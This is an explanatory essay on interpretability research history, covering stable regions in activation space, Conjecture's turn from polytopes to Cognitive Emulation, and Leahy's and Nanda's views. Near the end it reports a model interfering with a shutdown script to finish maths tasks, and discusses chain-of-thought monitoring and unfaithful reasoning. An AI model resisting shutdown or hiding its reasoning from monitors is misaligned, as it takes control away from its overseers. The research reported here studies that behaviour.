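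One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". The output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then barely changed again. When the prompts were more alike, as with a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed fairly steadily. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions, within which small changes have little effect on the output. The output jumps when the path between two prompts crosses from one region into another.

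They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while models with random weights showed almost steady change. The objection that even random networks have polytopes therefore doesn't apply to stable regions.

These regions also appear to be much larger than polytopes. The MLP blocks in Qwen2 have gates, whose sign roughly corresponds to a ReLU neuron being on or off. In the last layer of the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates had different signs at the two ends of a path, but the output usually jumped only once. The path probably crossed even more polytope boundaries than this, because the count covers only one of 24 layers and misses gates that switch and then switch back. Janiak and colleagues still called their evidence on size indirect because they had not measured the regions directly.

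This result fits Black and colleagues' proposal that the meaningful unit is a group of nearby polytopes with similar functions. Most single boundaries seem to have little effect on the output, which counts against giving them much weight. But Janiak and colleagues compared the gates only at the ends of each path, so their count can't show whether boundaries are densest where the output jumps, as the polytope lens would predict. Stable regions are also compatible with features being directions, since a network that filters out small amounts of interference should ignore small changes.

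Whether the regions correspond to meaning is less clear. Janiak and colleagues measured each curve's maximum slope, on a scale where perfectly steady change scores 1. Pairs that scored below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, even when the sentences had nothing else in common, and pairs that scored above 10 ended in different tokens. This soon after the first layer, the regions may mostly reflect which token came last. The jump remained, though smoother, when they changed activations after the seventh layer of a larger Qwen2 model. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

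Janiak and colleagues used polytopes as a comparison, and named other studies of small changes to activations as the work they were building on.

### Parameter decomposition

By 2025 Sharkey was working on a method that breaks up a network's parameters, meaning its weights and biases, instead of its activations. Sharkey described it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The method looks for components that add up to the original parameters. Each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

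Parameter decomposition resembles spline codes in that both identify the weights that matter for a particular input. In a ReLU network, a spline code does this by picking out the neurons whose weights affect the output. Parameter decomposition learns how to group the weights, so one component can involve parts of many neurons. Several components can be active together, which avoids the main weakness of clustering. Sharkey traced parameter decomposition to problems with sparse autoencoders and to Bushnaq's thinking about how to decompose networks, so the resemblance doesn't show that it grew out of the polytope work.

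## Why Conjecture moved from interpretability to Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture changed course in stages, and its reasons changed too, so a good reason for one step may not justify another. In November 2022 it judged that polytopes had almost no practical use, and in the same document it narrowed its research to a single agenda because money was short. In February 2023 it proposed Cognitive Emulation, a new way of building AI. The following month, its chief executive, Connor Leahy, argued in a talk that most interpretability research would probably do harm.

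### The affordance test

On 23 November 2022, the day after the polytope paper reached arXiv, Conjecture published a review of its first eight months. The Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* page credits the review to the three founders and Chris Scammell. All three founders had co-written the polytope paper, so they were largely criticizing their own work when they judged polytopes in the review.

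Conjecture measured progress in interpretability by new affordances, meaning concrete things that a result lets researchers do for the first time. Polytopes offered a new perspective but no new affordances. Conjecture saw no clear way to use them to interpret networks better and called their current practical utility "negligible", though it acknowledged that they might bring future affordances closer.

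Black and colleagues had particularly wanted a way to tell the range over which a direction can be trusted, but their experiments had found only its inner limit.

Conjecture also admitted that it had spent too long responding to feedback and polishing the paper, partly to attract funding and partly because it was afraid of embarrassing itself. It had spent a few months making its research easy for funders to follow and assess, and later decided that it had overestimated how much this helped. These mistakes slowed the work, but they don't show whether polytopes are a good idea.

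Most of the company's other projects did no better. *Simulators*, a popular post about how to think of GPT-like models, had taken months, but experienced alignment researchers did not find its framing helpful. Refine, a programme for five independent researchers, had failed to produce radically new research agendas. The company's philosophical work had mostly pointed at the hard problem without making progress on it. Conjecture wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works", and it had none. Because almost every project failed this test, the failure of any one is weak evidence against that project in particular.

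Basic research often takes a long time to become useful, and the polytope post was only two months old. Elhage and colleagues published their toy models of superposition that same September. Those models also gave researchers no new tool at first, but sparse autoencoders, which became the field's main tool, are based on the idea they illustrated. An affordance test applied this early can't show whether research will eventually be useful.

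Conjecture answered that there was no time to wait. It expected powerful AI soon and thought alignment research had to move much faster than ordinary science. The strength of this answer depends on the forecast. Suppose a line of research needs ten years to become useful. If powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the research has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of being ready in time. If the yearly chance is 5%, the research has about a 60% chance. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to drop slow projects, but some interpretability projects are quick.

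### One agenda, with interpretability still in it

Conjecture still believed that a larger portfolio of research bets offered the best chance of success, but it narrowed its portfolio "for the time being" because it had limited funding. Money for alignment had been tight even before what the company called "recent events", probably the collapse that month of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture's founding announcement had named FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, among its investors.

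A shortage of money could explain why Conjecture cut back on projects, but not how it chose which to keep. The new agenda largely combined the company's earlier ones. Conjecture planned to bring together mechanistic interpretability, research on language models, epistemology (the study of how to make progress on a problem like alignment) and research tools. According to the Alignment Forum page, its initial directions had been scalable mechanistic interpretability, new frames for reasoning about language models, and the history and philosophy of alignment.

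By November 2022, Conjecture had lost confidence in one interpretability project, but it was pleased with its interpretability team and more confident in the team's newer projects. The team had replaced long projects with short cycles of work, and Conjecture thought it had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. The company gave no measure of this, but it promised several new results within a month or so, and the sparse autoencoder post by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge appeared in December.

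### What Cognitive Emulation proposed

On 25 February 2023, Leahy and Alfour announced a new main research direction. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a plan to build AI that reasons in human-like, understandable steps, so that its developers can predict and limit what it can do. The aim was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. People could leave a fully aligned AGI unsupervised because it would pursue their interests. A bounded system would still need a careful user, but its developers would know what it could not do.

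Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone understanding how. Most of modern machine learning is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. Developers of a Cognitive Emulation system would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where they used it. Conjecture compared this to Rust, a programming language that prevents unsafe uses of memory except in code that the programmer has marked as unsafe.

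Conjecture proposed emulating human reasoning, not the brain. A reasoning step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as its output matched what human reasoning would produce and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. Uploading, by contrast, would copy a particular person's brain into a computer. An upload might be trustworthy because the original person was, but its inner workings would still be a black box.

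Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) gives more detail. Developers would break human reasoning into explicit steps, build a small component for each, use language models sparingly, and keep a person involved. Suppose a company wants to know which of its contracts expire this year. One large model could read them all and return a list, but nobody would know how it had produced it. A Cognitive Emulation system might use a small model only to copy the expiry date from each contract, ordinary code to compare the dates, and a person to check doubtful cases. The small model is still Magic, but the code can reject any output that is not a date, and a person can check a date against the contract.

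Conjecture hoped to use such systems to speed up alignment research. It acknowledged that a malicious or negligent user could still cause disaster, and described the change as a move from the risk of misalignment to the risk of misuse. The July page also invited businesses to request a demonstration. The company had regretted not building products sooner, and a method for building reliable software is easier to sell than research into how networks work. Conjecture did not give this commercial appeal as a reason for leaving interpretability, but it may have made the move easier.

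### Objections to the proposal

Several forum commenters complained that the February post gave no concrete research path. One called it a wish rather than a research agenda, arguing that anyone who knew how to build humanlike systems without Magic would have little of the alignment problem left to solve. Conjecture had said it would withhold most technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Secrecy makes sense if the methods would also help those companies, but it left outsiders unable to judge whether the plan could work.

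Other readers doubted that Cognitive Emulation could compete with mainstream AI. One thought it resembled attempts at AI before deep learning, which had worked far less well than deep learning. Another liked the idea but expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and expected mainstream machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous in about five. A more hopeful reader pointed to the sequencing of the human genome, where a competitor started about seven years late with a different technology and finished at about the same time.

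The genome example shows that a late start can be overcome, but the latecomer there had a faster method, while Conjecture conceded that its own path to AGI was slower. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, a chess program that needed a great deal of specialised human work, and the faster path to AlphaZero, which was simpler and much stronger. The reader who expected a wait of 10 to 15 years concluded that someone would have to slow the development of dangerous AI to gain time. The February post had no plan for this, which is a serious gap in a proposal meant to help before the first AGI arrives.

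One reader also objected that a small company does the most good by producing parts that others can use, and gave Conjecture's interpretability work as an example. The reader thought Cognitive Emulation was so disconnected from other research that it would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful. Conjecture's own verdict on polytopes was nearly the reverse, since others could use that work but it had led to nothing practical. Someone else replied that nobody knows how to solve alignment, so it is good for a few groups to try something very different, even with a high risk of achieving nothing. That is a fair reason for the field to have such a project, but less of a reason for a company to put most of its effort into one.

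The most basic objection was that humans are hard to interpret too. Conjecture wanted an AI's skill at chess, for example, to come from the same kind of thinking as a person's. A chess player answered that most of the skill is an opaque intuition about which moves look good, which players can't pass on in words, plus a little calculation. The player thought AlphaZero worked in much the same way. If so, a faithful emulation of a chess player would contain a lot of Magic.

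A reader with a background in neuroscience replied that an emulation would still be easier to study than a brain, because developers could read and edit its weights, restore it to an earlier state and rerun it thousands of times. But developers can already do all of this with current networks, and it hasn't made those networks understandable.

Conjecture's better answer was that people have long experience of what humans can do and how they fail, not that humans are inherently safe. But that experience comes from people working at human speed. As another reader pointed out, a thousand emulations running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system, and we could not infer the group's limits from the limits of each emulation.

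### Did Cognitive Emulation replace interpretability?

Interpretability researchers take a trained network and try to work out what its parts do, whereas developers using Cognitive Emulation choose the parts and decide what each one will do in advance, so they have less to work out afterwards.

Narrow components may not need interpretability if ordinary code can restrict their output. In the contract example, code limits what the small model can return, so nobody needs to know how it finds a date. But this doesn't work for a component that writes a legal argument or a research plan, because no simple check separates acceptable text from harmful text. To limit such a component, developers would need extensive testing, some knowledge of its internals, or a way to break its job into smaller steps.

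Conjecture seems to have recognised this. It wanted understandable building blocks, credited Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and others with similar ideas, and wrote that researchers could still learn a massive amount about alignment from existing systems. One reader took the proposal to mean a lot of mechanistic interpretability, with researchers explaining a language model one subsystem at a time until little Magic remained. The proposal therefore made interpretability a supporting tool instead of the main route to safety. Conjecture did not mention polytopes in the proposal, nor did it announce there or in the November review that it had closed its interpretability team.

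### Leahy's case against most interpretability research

In March 2023, a month after the proposal, Leahy gave a talk at MIT on why mechanistic interpretability might not make AGI safer. He summarised the talk in a forum post that August and added that by default the research would probably be "net dangerous". Conjecture had made neither argument in its November review, so the talk is weak evidence of why the company had turned away from polytopes.

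Leahy's technical argument was that an AGI will keep learning, interact with its surroundings, and store or carry out large parts of its thinking outside its network. It might save a plan in a file, write a program to do a calculation, or ask another AI system for help. A researcher who understood every neuron would still need to understand the file, the program and the other system. The AGI could also reason about its own thinking, so a full explanation would have to cover how it learns.

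One commenter expected an AGI to keep most of its thinking inside the model, because moving data in and out is slow and improving itself would be more efficient. Leahy strongly disagreed, but called this a crux and admitted he might be wrong. Another commenter thought the problem had already arrived, because existing AI systems could write and run their own software and call other companies' systems.

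If Leahy is right about where the thinking will happen, studying the network is not enough, but it could still be useful. A tool that detected an intention to deceive could help even if it could not follow the whole plan.

Leahy's political argument was that most interpretability research will make AI more capable without giving people more control over it. A company that understands its models better can use that knowledge to improve them, and has little incentive to give up those gains or submit to monitoring. Leahy called the work of Olah's team brilliant but very early, and thought its main effect for now was to make AI companies such as Anthropic look safer than they were.

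One commenter suggested sharing results only with people focused on safety, but recognized this would be hard to enforce once some of them took jobs at companies building more powerful AI. The summary gave no examples of interpretability results that had made AI more capable, so the argument rested mainly on a view of how companies behave. The same argument applies to Cognitive Emulation, since a better way to build reliable AI is valuable to any AI company. Conjecture had withheld the approach's technical details for much the same reason.

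### Nanda's lower ambitions

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also became more pessimistic but stayed in the field. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he said he no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy very powerful ones. He thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably unachievable, and now expected interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards, with a high chance of a moderately large benefit instead of a low chance of an enormous one.

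This change does not necessarily make the work less valuable. A 5% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit of 10 both have an expected value of 5. Nanda thought the expected value of going into the field had fallen little, if at all. Someone who counts only benefits of 100 would think it had fallen steeply, and Conjecture came close to that standard by demanding results that "really work". Nanda and Conjecture could therefore agree about what interpretability is likely to achieve and still disagree about whether to pursue it.

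Nanda's examples also complicate Leahy's technical argument. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model has perhaps 100 layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it produces the next word, so longer reasoning has to pass through the written text, where people can read it. Some of the thinking moves outside the network, as Leahy expected, but here that makes it easier to monitor.

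Nanda's team used this to investigate a model that interfered with a script meant to shut it down while it was working on maths problems. In its written reasoning, the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the task. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting, and they did not need to analyse the network's internals.

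However, a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful record of how it reached its answer. In another experiment, researchers asked models to compare two things and then asked again with the order reversed. The models sometimes gave inconsistent answers and justified each one without mentioning the order. Nanda also warned that training a model to produce reasoning that looks good could make that reasoning useless for monitoring.

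Nanda stayed in interpretability partly for personal reasons. Nanda enjoyed its problems and quick feedback, and expected to be much less effective elsewhere. Nanda also thought interpretability attracted more than its share of people, and advised anyone without a strong preference to choose a more neglected area of AI safety.

### What followed

By December 2024 Conjecture was presenting its programme as a form of software engineering. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, defined cognitive software as programs for tasks that one could give to an intern on a sheet of paper but could not yet write as ordinary code. They planned five phases, with Cognitive Emulation as the last:

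1. Tactics, a platform for building and running programs that use language models.
2. CTAC, a programming language designed for such programs.
3. Ways to combine many small programs without losing track of what the whole system can do.
4. Training methods that show what a model has learned from each addition to its knowledge.
5. Programs that emulate human reasoning.

Leahy and Alfour illustrated the third phase with Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them for harder tasks. People can read these programs, and the system can gain abilities without anyone training a larger model. But the collection soon became messy. Early programs were sensible, such as one for crafting a chest, but later ones included a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. People may be able to read each program without understanding the whole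 collection, and the original proposal had a similar problem.

Leahy and Alfour said that developers can't know everything an already trained model contains, and that "reverse engineering seems hopeless". Their long-term alternative was to train a model first on patterns of language without facts, then add facts one by one and watch how it generalises from them, but this was too expensive for Conjecture to attempt. The company still used interpretability to help build software. It had developed "neural debuggers", which analyse a network's internals to help programmers fix their prompts.

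Leahy and Alfour, who co-wrote the polytope paper, led the new programme. Their co-author Sharkey continued in interpretability, first at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that Sharkey co-founded, and then at the interpretability company Goodfire.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. Leahy, who had led the company until then, became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit Leahy had previously advised. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* sets out the goal of preventing human extinction by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI. Conjecture had at first dismissed coordination between AI developers as unrealistic, but had changed its mind by the November 2022 review. The February 2023 proposal had left open how to stop others from building dangerous AI before a safer kind is ready, and Leahy now works on that problem.
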